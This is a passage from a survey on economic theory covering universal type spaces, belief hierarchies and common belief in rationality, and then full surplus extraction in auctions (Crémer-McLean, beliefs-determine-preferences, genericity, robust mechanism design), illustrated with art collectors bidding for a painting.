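3. The types of the new space are all the descriptions that occur in some type space.
4. The probability that a description gives to e is the largest p for which the list contains "player i gives probability at least p to e".

For example, H's description includes the statements that she gives probability at least 0.8 to her rival having value 2, and that she gives probability at least 0.8 to her rival giving probability at least 0.8 to her having value 2. The highest figure that makes either statement true of H' is 0.2, so H and H' become different types.

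This method doesn't need an extension theorem, because each description comes from a type that already has a countably additive distribution, and the new type inherits it. The new space is universal because type morphisms preserve descriptions and each type in the new space is its own description, so the only possible morphism into it sends each type to its description. All its hierarchies are coherent, but for some choices of Θ it leaves out coherent hierarchies that no type could have. When Θ is finite, every coherent hierarchy is one that some type could have, and the space is the same as the one Mertens and Zamir built.

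Heifetz and Samet's proof hardly uses the fact that beliefs are probabilities. It also works for measures of belief that aren't additive, provided that an event never gets a lower value than an event it contains, and that the values along a growing or shrinking sequence of events approach the value of its limit. Knowledge doesn't satisfy the second condition. Someone can know that a stolen painting will turn up one day without knowing, for any number of years, that it will turn up within that time. By contrast, if beliefs are probabilities, someone certain that the painting will turn up must give "within n years" a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. In a separate paper, Heifetz and Samet showed that there is no universal space for knowledge.

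### Finitely additive beliefs

Countable additivity is a strong assumption. Leonard Savage's axioms, the standard foundation for subjective probability, imply only that probabilities add up over finitely many events. A person who satisfies them can think that every whole number is equally likely to be drawn, giving each number probability 0 and the whole set probability 1. Meier asks whether a universal type space still exists when players may have such beliefs.

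Whether a universal type space exists depends on which events the players can have beliefs about. Meier fixes an infinite cardinal κ and requires that combining fewer than κ events with "and" or "or" always gives another event. A universal type space exists for every such κ, subject to a technical restriction that excludes no interesting cases. The proof again collects descriptions, but the sentences can now be infinitely long.

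But if every subset of the type space has to count as an event, there is no universal type space, even with just two players and two states of nature, heads and tails. Meier shows this by adapting another example by Heifetz and Samet. He builds type spaces containing pairs of points that agree on every sentence up to some infinite level of "she believes that he believes" and disagree at the next level. For any limit we choose, one of these spaces has such a pair at every level up to that limit. Type morphisms preserve descriptions, so a universal space would also need a pair that first differs at each of these levels. But whatever the size of the universal space, one of Meier's spaces has more levels than it has pairs of points.

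With finitely additive beliefs, a full list of finite-order beliefs doesn't determine what a player believes. Meier cites Heifetz's result that some coherent lists have two different finitely additive extensions. Two types can therefore agree at every finite order and still hold different beliefs about their rivals' whole hierarchies.

### Is a complete structure universal?

Universality is difficult to check directly because its definition refers to every other type space. Completeness is easier to check because we only need to see whether each possible belief is held by some type in the structure itself.

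Every universal structure is complete. Guarino derives this from Lambek's lemma, a result in category theory. Given a universal structure T*, we build a structure U whose types are all the distributions over Θ and the types of T*. To make U a type structure, we replace each rival's type in T* by its belief, which is a type in U. Since T* is universal, there is a type morphism g from U to T*. Mapping each type in T* to its belief in U and then applying g gives a type morphism from T* to itself, which must be the identity because T* is universal. Because g is a type morphism, the belief of g(u), for any distribution u in U, is u with each rival's type mapped to U and back, which leaves u unchanged. So u is the belief of the type g(u), and T* is complete. According to Guarino, Meier gave the first proof that Heifetz and Samet's space is complete in a 2012 paper, using a logic with infinitely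 long sentences.

The reverse question is whether every complete structure contains all hierarchies. Friedenberg answered it in 2010 for structures with suitable topological properties, and Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), in *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, state the theorem in two parts. If the sets of types in a complete structure are Polish, it contains all finite-order beliefs. If they are compact and beliefs vary continuously with the type, it contains all hierarchies. De Vito's proof of a more general version has three steps:

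1. Choose any first-order belief, and add the assumption that the rival is certain to be of some fixed type. This gives a distribution over states and rival types, and by completeness some type holds it. The structure therefore contains every first-order belief.
2. Suppose the rival's types generate all beliefs up to order n. A belief of order n + 1 is about the state and the rival's beliefs up to order n. Replace each of those beliefs by a type that holds it, and completeness again provides a type with the resulting distribution. The replacements have to be measurable, which is why the proof needs a condition on the sets of types.
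3. For a whole hierarchy, consider the set of types that match it up to order n. These sets get smaller as n grows, but none of them is empty. With compactness and continuity, they must have a member in common, and that member matches the hierarchy at every order.

The last step can fail without compactness. For example, the set of numbers greater than n is nonempty for every n, but no number belongs to all of these sets.

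### A complete structure in which belief in rationality runs out

Friedenberg and Keisler turned this gap into a counterexample. In their setting, the players are uncertain about each other's strategies and not about payoffs, so the set of strategies takes the place of Θ. One of their examples is this game, in which each cell gives Ann's payoff first:

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays C | Bob plays R |
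|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays M | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

R always gives Bob 0, and L always gives him at least 1, so a rational Bob never plays R. If Ann is sure that Bob is rational, she is certain that D would give her 0, so she prefers U. That leaves U and M for Ann and L and C for Bob, and no further strategies drop out. The usual claim is that these are exactly the strategies consistent with *rationality and common belief in rationality*, meaning that both players are rational, both are certain of this, both are certain that both are certain of it, and so on without end.

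The claim is correct in the universal structure. Friedenberg and Keisler construct a complete structure in which no combination of strategies and types satisfies rationality and common belief in rationality. Each type is an infinite sequence of whole numbers (n₀, n₁, n₂, …). The first number, n₀, determines which strategies are best replies for the type. The second, n₁, determines the order at which the type's belief in the other player's rationality fails. The remaining numbers provide enough types to cover every belief that fits the first two. Since n₁ is always finite, no type believes in rationality at every order.

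Completeness does not rule this out. A complete structure has a type of Ann for every belief about Bob's types, but no type of Ann is certain that Bob believes in rationality at every order, because Bob has no such types. Let P_m be the set of Bob's strategy-type pairs that satisfy rationality and m orders of belief in it. As m grows, P_m shrinks to the empty set, so the probability that any given belief of Ann's assigns to P_m falls to zero. Each of her types therefore gives P_m less than probability 1 from some m onwards, and the same is true of Bob's types with the roles reversed.

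The complete structure has uncountably many types but leaves out some simple hierarchies. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will play L, certain that he is certain she will play U, and so on at every order. The complete structure doesn't contain this hierarchy, although a structure with one type per player generates it. The hierarchy also satisfies common belief in rationality if Ann plays U.

No problem appears at finitely many orders of belief, since for every m, the strategies consistent with rationality and m orders of belief in it are those that survive m + 1 rounds of deletion. Friedenberg and Keisler prove that such a structure exists for every finite two-player game in which no strategy is a best reply to every belief.

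The sets of types in Friedenberg and Keisler's construction are Polish and beliefs vary continuously, but the sets aren't compact. Friedenberg and Keisler also give a version with compact sets of types. They relabel each type as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and the set of all such sequences is compact. Every type keeps its hierarchy, but beliefs no longer vary continuously with the new labels. So neither compactness nor continuity is enough on its own.

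This makes the two conditions hard to interpret, because together they determine whether players can have common belief in rationality, even though they look like technical conveniences. Friedenberg and Keisler offer a better condition, which is that the structure contains every hierarchy that occurs in some finite type space. The strategies that survive deletion are then exactly those consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality. This condition concerns what the players can believe and doesn't depend on how a modeller labels the types.

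Even when the sets of types are not Polish, every complete structure contains all first-order beliefs, because the first step of De Vito's proof uses only completeness. It also contains every finite-order belief that occurs in a type space with countably many types. But Friedenberg and Keisler show that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, don't imply that every complete structure contains all second-order beliefs.

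Their argument uses structures in which every set of types is an event. Unless the set of real numbers is extraordinarily large, in a sense that the standard axioms can't establish, any distribution over types in such a structure puts all its weight on countably many of them. There is then a complete structure in which every belief of every finite order is concentrated in this way. In that structure, Bob can't think that the probability Ann gives to his playing L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary second-order belief, although an economist is unlikely to write down the type structure that excludes it.

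### Beliefs after surprises

So far each type has had only one distribution. In a game with several stages, a player may observe an event to which she gave probability zero, and Bayes' rule then doesn't determine her new beliefs. This happens if a collector is certain that her rival won't bid above 1, and the rival bids 1.2. For such cases, theorists give each type a *conditional probability system*, which specifies a distribution for each event the player might observe. The distributions have to satisfy the chain rule: if A is part of B and B is part of C, then P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C). In the example, A could be "the rival has value 2 and bids above 1", B "the rival bids above 1" and C the whole set of possibilities. Since the collector is certain that B won't happen, P(B | C) is zero and the chain rule doesn't determine P(A | B), so the type has to specify it.

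De Vito extends Friedenberg's theorem to these structures. Friedenberg's proof extends one distribution at a time, but doing this separately for each observable event may violate the chain rule, so De Vito replaces this step with a different construction. The same two conclusions follow, and the one about finite orders holds under a slightly weaker condition than Polish.

He also proves a partial converse. A structure is complete if it contains every hierarchy, has no redundant types and satisfies the same weak topological condition. The converse can fail if there are redundant types. In Friedenberg's example with one state, Ann's two types both have the only possible hierarchy, so the structure contains every hierarchy. But it isn't complete, because Bob has no type that is certain that Ann is t″.

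The part of De Vito's theorem that covers whole hierarchies applies only to structures that are complete, compact and continuous, and sometimes none exists. There may be none, for example, if values can be any number from 0 to 1 and a player can learn that her rival's value is at least 0.5. Guarino's existence theorem avoids this limitation because it produces a universal, complete structure without redundant types for every measurable space Θ and every collection of observable events, even an uncountable one.

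### Universal structures and infinite games

Even a universal structure doesn't guarantee that common belief in rationality has its usual consequences when players have infinitely many strategies. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, studies games for which every coherent hierarchy is available, which rules out the problem in Friedenberg and Keisler's example. A strategy is rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion of strategies that are not best replies to any belief about the remaining strategies. Zoble asks whether every rationalizable strategy is consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality.

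To show that every rationalizable strategy is consistent with rationality and belief in rationality at every order, we construct a type for each rationalizable strategy s. By definition, s is a best reply to some belief about which rationalizable strategy the rival will play. We choose one such belief for each s, and let t(s) be a type that holds it and is certain that a rival who plays s′ is of type t(s′). Each of these types believes in rationality at every order. But t(s) is a distribution over the rival's strategies and types, so the rival's type has to depend measurably on the rival's strategy. This requires a measurable choice of beliefs, called a *measurable uniformization*, which may not exist.

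Itai Arieli had already proved that the two notions agree when payoffs are bounded and continuous and the strategy sets are Polish. Zoble extends this to bounded payoffs that are limits of sequences of continuous functions, provided the strategy sets are also locally compact. This covers many games with discontinuous payoffs, such as auctions with a maximum bid, where a bidder's payoff jumps when she outbids her rival. For more irregular payoffs, the proof needs additional axioms of set theory.

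Zoble also considers rules other than best reply for which beliefs justify a strategy. The two notions agree for every such rule exactly when measurable choices of a certain kind are always possible. If they were, every set of real numbers would be measurable, which contradicts the axiom of choice, so in standard mathematics the two notions must disagree for some rules. If we assume the continuum hypothesis, the exceptions include a game with bounded payoffs and a rationalizable strategy that no hierarchy supports. This problem doesn't arise in finite games, because any choice of one belief for each of finitely many strategies is measurable.

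## 1985–2017: When beliefs reveal payoff types

The bidders L and H' share a belief but not a value, so a seller who learned their belief could not tell what the painting is worth to each of them. In papers published in 1985 and 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller can often take all of the bidders' profit by betting with them about each other's values. The bets work only if bidders who value the painting differently also hold different beliefs, unlike L and H'. Economists still disagree about how common that is.

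### Betting with the bidders

Suppose the seller of the painting runs a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the other bidder's bid. Each collector's best policy is then to bid her true value, whatever her rival does, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. L never makes a profit, because she loses to H, and against another L the price is 1, which is all the painting is worth to her. H makes a profit of 1 against L and nothing against another H. In the original two-bidder example, H gives probability 0.2 to facing L, so her expected profit is 0.2. Economists call this an *information rent*, since she earns it only because the seller doesn't know her value.

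The seller can take the rent by charging each bidder an entry fee that depends on what the other bidder reports. Let the fee be a if the other reports L and b if the other reports H. The seller wants L to expect to pay nothing and H to expect to pay 0.2:

- For L: 0.8a + 0.2b = 0
- For H: 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2

The solution is a = −1/15 and b = 4/15, so each bidder receives 1/15 if the other reports L and pays 4/15 if the other reports H. A bidder's fee depends only on the other's report, so she can't change it by lying. Both bidders are just willing to take part. The auction raises 1.4 on average and the fees add 0.2, for a total of 1.6. This equals the average of the higher of the two collectors' values for the painting, so the seller earns as much as if she knew both values.

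Now suppose that H' turns up. She has value 2 and L's belief:

| Bidder | Value | Probability that rival is L, H | Expected profit in the auction | Expected fee | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| H' | 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

H' evaluates the fee as L does and expects to pay nothing. She also expects a weak rival, so her expected profit is larger than H's, and she keeps all of it.

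Even without H', the scheme can require payments several times the painting's value. Suppose the values are almost independent, so that each type gives probability 0.51 to a rival of her own type. H's expected profit in the auction is then 0.49. To extract that profit, the seller must pay each bidder about 12.0 if the other reports L and charge her about 12.5 if the other reports H, though the painting is worth at most 2. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* lists work showing that full extraction can also fail if bidders dislike risk, have limited budgets or liability, or collude, or if sellers compete. These objections concern the size and form of the bets, whereas H' would defeat the scheme even if she were rich and indifferent to risk.

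### Beliefs that are averages of other beliefs

With more than two types, the seller offers a menu of fee schedules and each bidder picks the one she expects to cost her least. Let π(t) be type t's belief about whatever the fee depends on, such as the rival's report, and let v(t) be her rent. Crémer and McLean's condition, *convex independence*, is that no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs:

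**π(t) = Σ μ_s π(s), with weights μ_s that are nonnegative and add up to 1, only if μ_t = 1**

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, give a short version of the proof that this is enough when there are finitely many types:

1. Choose a type t. Since π(t) lies outside the set of averages of the other beliefs, a plane separates it from that set. This gives a bet z(t) that has an expected cost of zero for t and a positive expected cost for everyone else.
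2. Charge v(t) plus α times the bet. Type t expects to pay v(t) whatever α is.
3. Raise α until every other type s expects this schedule to cost more than her own rent. It is enough that α exceeds (v(s) − v(t)) / (π(s)·z(t)) for every s, where π(s)·z(t) is what s expects the bet to cost.
4. Do the same for every type. Each type's own schedule then takes exactly her rent, and no other schedule is cheaper for her.

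Full extraction can fail without the condition, as it does when we add a collector M who has value 1 and thinks her rival is equally likely to be L or H. Her belief is the average of L's and H's beliefs, so any fee schedule costs her the average of what it costs them. Full extraction requires every schedule on the menu to cost L at least 0 and H at least 0.2, since otherwise one of them would choose it and keep some profit. Each schedule therefore costs M at least 0.1. M expects no profit from the auction, so she stays away. Her belief still differs from L's and H's, so an observer who learned it could tell that her value is 1.

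In 1992 Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the analysis to a continuum of types, such as all values between 0 and 1. The sum in the condition becomes an integral, so the condition now requires that if π(t) = ∫ π(s) μ(ds) for a probability distribution μ over types, then μ puts all its weight on t. Under this condition the seller can use a finite menu to leave every type with a rent of at most ε, for any ε > 0. Lopomo and colleagues show that she can't always get the whole rent, even with an infinite menu. In their counterexample, no suitable bet exists for some type t, because any bet that has zero cost for t and no negative cost for any type also has zero cost for another type with a higher rent. Convex independence rules this out when there are finitely many types.

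### Beliefs that determine preferences

The part of these conditions that fails for H' is Neeman's *beliefs-determine-preferences* property (BDP). A common prior is one probability distribution over everybody's types from which all the bidders derive their beliefs. It has this property for a bidder if some set of her types has probability one and no two types in that set hold the same belief. Heifetz and Neeman use this definition in a setting where any two types differ in value or belief, so two types with the same belief must have different values.

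Heifetz and Neeman define a bidder's belief as a distribution over only the other bidders' types, so that BDP doesn't hold trivially. This definition also matches the bets a seller can use. The seller can bet with a collector about the rival's report, which the collector doesn't control. Only the collector's own report could settle a bet about her value, and she would report whatever won the bet.

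Heifetz and Neeman prove that full extraction requires BDP. Consider a mechanism that takes the full value of one bidder, whatever that value is:

1. The bidder can stay out, so no type pays more on average than her value times her chance of winning. To collect her full value, the seller has to let her win with probability one and leave her with an expected profit of zero.
2. If BDP fails, there are types with the same belief and different values v' < v, and both kinds have positive probability.
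3. The type with value v can report that her value is v'. Since she has the same belief about the others, she expects to win for sure and to pay v', which gives her a profit of v − v'.
4. Telling the truth must give her at least as much, or she would lie. Her expected profit is therefore positive, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning applies when the seller uses another mechanism. If the painting always goes to the collector who values it more, and a coin toss settles ties, L expects to win with probability 0.4. H' values the painting at 1 more than L does and can win equally often by claiming to be L, so she gets at least 0.4. The seller can reduce her rent below the 0.8 she keeps in the second-price auction, but can't eliminate it without selling to L less often.

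The losses can be much larger with many people. Neeman gives an example in which people contribute voluntarily to a public good and their beliefs do not determine their preferences. As Heifetz and Neeman summarize it, the good should always be provided, but the probability that any mechanism can provide it falls to zero as the number of people grows, even if their private information is highly correlated. Correlation is therefore not enough to avoid these losses, since people with different payoffs must also have different beliefs.

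### Mixtures of models

Crémer and McLean's result seemed to apply almost everywhere. If a two-by-two table of type probabilities has p and q in the first row and r and s in the second, the two types of bidder 1 hold the same belief only if ps = qr, and nearly any change to the numbers breaks that equality. In the original example, ps is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and qr is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the beliefs differ. More generally, if the number of types is fixed and fees can depend on at least as many contingencies as a bidder has types, convex independence holds for an open set of beliefs with full *Lebesgue measure*, the ordinary notion of volume.

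Heifetz and Neeman reach the opposite conclusion by letting the number of types vary. Suppose nature chooses the original example, model A, with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.1, and the choice is common knowledge among the bidders. In model B each of the four pairs of values has probability 0.25, so the values are independent and both types of each bidder give probability 0.5 to each type of rival. In the combined model each bidder has four types, two from A and two from B. The two from B share a belief, so BDP fails. It would still fail if B had a probability of one in a million, because BDP requires beliefs to reveal values with probability one.

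A mixture of two BDP priors, on the other hand, is always BDP. If it were not, some belief would come with value 1 in one model and value 2 in the other. With a common prior, the rivals that a bidder with this belief considers possible also consider her possible. These rivals would belong to both models, so they would have to be certain that anyone with her belief has value 1 and also certain that she has value 2, which is impossible.

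A *face* of a convex set is a convex subset that contains a mixture of two points only if it contains both points, as an edge of a triangle does. In any convex family of priors with at least one non-BDP member, the BDP priors form a proper face, which contains every prior that allows full extraction. In both the family of all priors on finite type spaces and the family of all priors on the universal type space, this face has infinitely many fewer dimensions than the whole family.

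Heifetz and Neeman also prove a measure-theoretic version. These families are infinite-dimensional and have no uniform notion of volume, so the proof uses a substitute called *shyness*. A set is shy if some measure assigns zero to it and to every shifted copy of it. On the straight line from a BDP prior to a non-BDP one, only the starting point is BDP, and each shifted copy of the BDP set also meets the line in at most one point. Length along the line therefore assigns zero to the BDP set and to all its shifted copies, so the set is shy. In this sense, full extraction is generically impossible.

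The conflict with Crémer and McLean arises because the family of models with two types per bidder is not convex. Mixing A and B produces a model with four types per bidder. Heifetz and Neeman think a convex family is the natural one, since a seller who could believe in either A or B could also be unsure which is right.

Full extraction fails for a prior that gives B probability 0.001, but the seller loses very little. The seller can use the fees in A and an ordinary second-price auction in B. In B, each collector has value 2 half the time and then expects a profit of 0.5, so together they keep 0.5 on average. The seller's expected loss is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, out of a surplus of about 1.6. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that for some small fixed ε, the priors that let the seller extract a share 1 − ε of the surplus are not shy, and neither are the priors that don't.

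### Which priors are close to which

Other authors used topological notions of genericity. These depend on which models count as close. A set is *dense* if it has members arbitrarily close to every point, and *open* if it includes everything sufficiently close to each of its members. A set is *residual* if it contains the intersection of a sequence of open dense sets, and many mathematicians treat residual sets as large.

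Heifetz and Neeman observe that, under weak convergence, the BDP priors and the non-BDP priors are both dense among the priors on the universal type space, so density alone doesn't settle which kind is typical. For example, changing the probabilities in B from 0.25 to 0.26 when the values agree, and to 0.24 when they differ, makes B a BDP prior. Adding a tiny chance of B to A makes A a non-BDP prior.

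Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, argued that BDP models are also rare in a topological sense. Chen and Xiong (2011), in *The genericity of beliefs-determine-preferences models revisited*, found difficulties with this approach. They proposed a different definition, BDP\*, closer to the one used by Heifetz and Neeman, and proved that BDP\* models are topologically generic. Whether such models are generic also depends on the definition of a model. Both papers define a model as a common prior on a part of the universal type space that contains no smaller self-contained part. The mixture of A and B isn't a model in this sense, since A and B are both self-contained.

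In 2013 Chen and Xiong turned from BDP to extraction itself and proved that a residual set of common priors allows the seller to take almost the whole expected surplus. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) explain the argument in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*. Any prior is close to priors with finitely many types, and among these Crémer and McLean's condition holds generically, so priors that allow full extraction are dense. To show openness, they start with one of these priors and reduce every payment in its mechanism by a small amount η. Under any sufficiently close prior, the new mechanism still takes all but 2η from a set of types with probability at least 1 − η. The seller excludes any remaining type who would lose by taking part, which loses little surplus because these types are so unlikely.

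This works because of the discount. Heifetz and Neeman had conjectured that a mechanism exactly optimal for one prior would do much worse under others arbitrarily close to it. For example, if the seller charges exactly 2 and the high value falls slightly to 1.99, that bidder leaves, though she would have stayed at a price of 1.98. Chen and Xiong's theorem is compatible with the conjecture because it concerns mechanisms that leave bidders a small margin.

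Gizatulina and Hellwig point out three limits of the theorem. It applies only when the seller can exclude people individually, which is impossible for a public good such as clean air. It concerns only expected surplus, so a few unlikely types may keep large rents. It also relies on a topology in which priors with finitely many types are dense, as they are in the product topology but not in stricter ones such as the uniform weak topology.

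Both kinds of genericity can also behave oddly. If we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the first with an interval of length 0.0005, the second with one half as long, and so on, the union of these intervals is open and dense, but its total length is at most 0.001. If we repeat this with ever shorter intervals and keep only the numbers that are covered every time, we get a residual set of length zero. Heifetz and Neeman give an equally awkward example for shyness, which concerns whether a probability distribution over the real numbers gives a particular number positive probability. If we fix the distribution, the answer is no for all but countably many numbers. But if we fix the number, the distributions that give it positive probability have a shy complement, so the answer is generically yes. The topological notion has the same problem. So when the two notions disagree about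 BDP, neither is obviously the right one.

### Rich objects of belief

Gizatulina and Hellwig (2014) come closest to a positive answer to this report's title question in *Beliefs, payoffs, information*. They study the function that maps each of a player's types to her belief about the others. If the types form a finite-dimensional set, the functions with the BDP property are topologically generic among all belief functions. The 2011 working paper of the same title states two conditions: the set of objects about which players form beliefs must be "sufficiently rich", and players must derive their beliefs by conditioning on their information, which includes their own payoffs.

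The proof uses a classical theorem about *embeddings*, which are continuous functions that send different points to different points. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2015) state the theorem in *The Genericity of the McAfee-Reny Condition for Full Surplus Extraction*. If a compact set has dimension n and the target has dimension at least 2n + 1, then embeddings are residual among the continuous functions from the set to the target.

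An example shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose a collector's value can be anything from 1 to 2, so that n = 1, and two numbers describe her belief: the probability that her rival's value is above 1.5 and the probability that the resale market is strong. As her value rises from 1 to 2, these two numbers trace a curve in the plane. If the curve crosses itself, two different values share the same belief. Changing the curve slightly moves the crossing but doesn't remove it. With a third number, such as the probability that the rival has seen a condition report on the painting, the curve runs through three-dimensional space, and lifting one strand slightly at the crossing separates it from the other.

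Richness therefore helps if it adds payoff possibilities for the player's rivals, because she then has more to hold beliefs about. Extra dimensions in her own payoffs make the theorem's requirement harder to meet, because they raise n. If a collector has separate values for the two halves of a diptych, n is 2 and the theorem requires five dimensions of belief instead of three. The requirement is easy to meet in models with infinitely many types, since the probability distributions over an infinite set form an infinite-dimensional space.

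Even where the theorem applies, it lets us infer a player's value from her belief, but not her belief from her value. In these models a type can include signals as well as a value, so two collectors with value 2 and different signals typically hold different beliefs.

Under the theorem, the belief that L and H' share is also a coincidence. In the version of the example with signals, they share it because a collector's value gives her no further information about her rival once she knows her own signal. Her value becomes slightly informative if the probability that she is H' and her rival is H rises from 0.010 to 0.011, and the probability that she is L and her rival is H falls from 0.090 to 0.089. H' then gives probability 0.216 to her rival being H, while L gives 0.198, so their beliefs differ and convex independence holds.

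In theory, the seller can then take the whole surplus. To stop H' from choosing the schedule meant for L, she could pay anyone who chooses it about 8 if the rival is L or H', and charge them about 32 if the rival is H. But a collector who values the painting at 1 would then have to risk 32. The seller would also need to know the two beliefs precisely, since the scheme depends on a difference of less than 0.02 between them. So I don't think the scheme shows that H' is no problem in practice.

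Gizatulina (2009), in *Essays in Mechanism Design*, reached similar conclusions for finite type sets, arguing that in most tables of probabilities no row is a combination of the others. The thesis also shows that hierarchies of belief about payoffs can be too coarse a description. Two models can generate the same payoffs and hierarchies even though one contains signals that the hierarchies leave out. A mechanism in which people report those signals can then achieve outcomes that are impossible if they report only payoffs and hierarchies. The modeller therefore chooses which facts count as objects of belief, and this choice affects how much a seller can extract.

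### The whole universal type space and its parts

BDP is necessary for full extraction, but M showed that it isn't sufficient, so the 2014 theorem doesn't establish that extraction is generic. Gizatulina and Hellwig's 2017 paper fills this gap, splitting the general condition for almost full extraction into two parts. The first is BDP, which requires types with different payoffs to have different beliefs. The second rules out M by requiring that if a type's belief is an average of several types' beliefs, all of those types share that belief.

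They prove that McAfee and Reny's condition holds for a residual set of continuous belief functions when every player has infinitely many types. The result requires beliefs to lie in an infinite-dimensional space. If a curve of beliefs in the plane bends inwards, the beliefs in the bend are averages of beliefs elsewhere on the curve, and this remains true after any small adjustment. The same problem arises in any finite number of dimensions. With infinitely many dimensions, they can approximate the original function by one built from finitely many linearly independent beliefs, which makes it possible to tell distant types apart.

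In the universal type space, a type's hierarchy determines its belief, so there are no alternative belief functions to compare. Because the space contains both (1, b) and (2, b) for every belief b about the others, it violates BDP in what Heifetz and Neeman call the most extreme possible way, and full extraction is impossible on the space as a whole.

Gizatulina and Hellwig ask instead which compact subsets of the space allow almost full extraction. They call two subsets close if every type in each is close to some type in the other. If a subset contains (1, b) and (2, b), we can replace (2, b) with (2, b'), where b' is a very slightly different belief. The new subset is close to the old one, but these two types no longer share a belief. Gizatulina and Hellwig show that the subsets satisfying McAfee and Reny's condition are residual among all compact subsets in the product topology and, assuming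 the continuum hypothesis, in the uniform weak topology.

This doesn't conflict with the failure on the whole space, which is one exceptional subset among many. Even a fine grid of types that comes close to every type in the space can satisfy the condition after small adjustments, but those adjustments remove the types that would make the condition fail. A seller can rely on the theorem if she is confident that (2, b) can't occur while (2, b') can, but not if she knows only that the bidder's belief is near b.

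Gizatulina and Hellwig also question the families of models that Heifetz and Neeman consider. Such a family must contain every finite combination of its members. Under some conditions on the type sets, it can contain only countably many models, and families with at least one member that blocks full extraction are topologically rare. Gizatulina and Hellwig still agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in reality, but they think this is because sellers don't know the bidders' belief functions, and that economists should model that ignorance directly.

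### Beliefs the seller knows only roughly

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* gives each type a set of possible beliefs and requires the seller's mechanism to work for every belief in the set. In the leading example, each belief in the set puts weight 1 − ε on a known belief and weight ε on an arbitrary one.

L's probability of facing H was 0.2 and now lies between 0.2(1 − ε) and 0.2(1 − ε) + ε. H's probability of facing H was 0.8 and now lies between 0.8(1 − ε) and 0.8(1 − ε) + ε. The ranges do not overlap if ε is below 0.375, and the seller can still extract everything by adjusting the fees. At ε = 0.4, L's range is 0.12 to 0.52 and H's is 0.48 to 0.88, so either type might hold any belief between 0.48 and 0.52. If the seller offers them two different fee schedules, both schedules must have the same expected cost at every shared belief, or one of the types would switch.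 Two schedules with the same expected cost at two different probabilities are identical, so the seller can offer only one. If her own belief is among those L might hold, her best choice is a fixed fee equal to L's rent, which is zero, and H keeps her profit.

Whether full extraction is generic also depends on whether beliefs are precise. The slightest change can make two identical precise beliefs differ, but when beliefs are ranges, those that overlap still overlap after a small change, and those that are separate stay separate. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon prove that full extraction is then neither generically possible nor generically impossible, in both the topological and the measure-theoretic senses. This seems to describe the seller's position better than either side's theorem for precise beliefs, because how much she can extract depends on how much she knows.

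With a continuum of types, even slight imprecision can matter. If beliefs change continuously with values, a collector with value 1.500 and one with value 1.501 hold almost the same belief, and their ranges overlap however small ε is. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, show that in several standard settings this leaves only *ex post incentive compatible* mechanisms, in which telling the truth is best whatever the other players' types are. The second-price auction without the seller's bets is one such mechanism.

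Some recent papers don't rely on inferring payoffs from beliefs. Zhou (2025) studies designers who know the distribution of only some parts of people's private information and judge a mechanism by its worst case. The parts whose distribution they don't know may include bidders' beliefs about one another. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025), people don't initially know their own payoff types, and the planner rewards them for acquiring information that predicts summary statistics of other people's reports. The planner does this without knowing the underlying distribution or using anyone's reported beliefs to infer what that person wants.

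## 2005 onwards: Mechanism design without one belief per payoff type

A seller who bets with collectors about their rivals has to know which beliefs go with which values. Most applied models give the seller this knowledge by assuming that all bidders with the same value have the same belief. Since about 2005, researchers in *mechanism design*, the study of how to choose the rules of auctions, votes and contracts, have increasingly tried to do without that assumption.

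### Why the naive type space became standard

Naive type spaces are popular because they are simple to write down. The modeller chooses one probability distribution over the bidders' values, such as the table for L and H, and assumes that each bidder derives her belief from that distribution and her own value. Chung and Ely (2004), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, write that auction theory and mechanism design use this model "almost without exception".

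In such a model the bidders all know the distribution, know that the others know it, and so on. If the values are independent, every bidder's belief is therefore common knowledge. With almost any other distribution, it is common knowledge that bidders with different values hold different beliefs. Chung and Ely point out that the best auction is very different in these two cases, so a seemingly technical assumption can determine which auction is best.

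In the textbook model with independent private values, first-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue on average. In 2006, Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris changed the model by letting each bidder see a noisy signal of her opponent's value as well as her own value, so two bidders with the same value could hold different beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2012) report in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* that the two auctions then raise different amounts, and that neither raises more in general.

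The economist Robert Wilson had complained about this kind of assumption in 1987. He thought it reasonable to treat the rules of a trading game as common knowledge, but not one person's probability assessment of another's preferences. He expected game theory to progress through "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". Many theorists responded by considering only rules under which people have a reason to tell the truth whatever they believe. Bergemann and Morris asked whether they could derive this restriction from weaker assumptions about beliefs instead of imposing it from the start.

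### Separating payoff types from beliefs

Their 2005 paper starts with a payoff environment, which contains only the possible outcomes, the payoff types and everyone's payoffs. It leaves out beliefs, which enter only with the type space, where each type has a payoff type and a belief, as in Harsanyi's model. The same payoff environment therefore goes with a whole range of type spaces, and we can order them by how much they take for granted:

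1. In a naive type space with a common prior, each payoff type has one belief, and all the beliefs come from one distribution.
2. In a naive type space without a common prior, each payoff type still has one belief, but L and H need not agree on any table of probabilities.
3. In a general type space, one payoff type can have several beliefs, as when H' joins H.
4. In the universal type space, every payoff type occurs with every coherent hierarchy of beliefs about the others.

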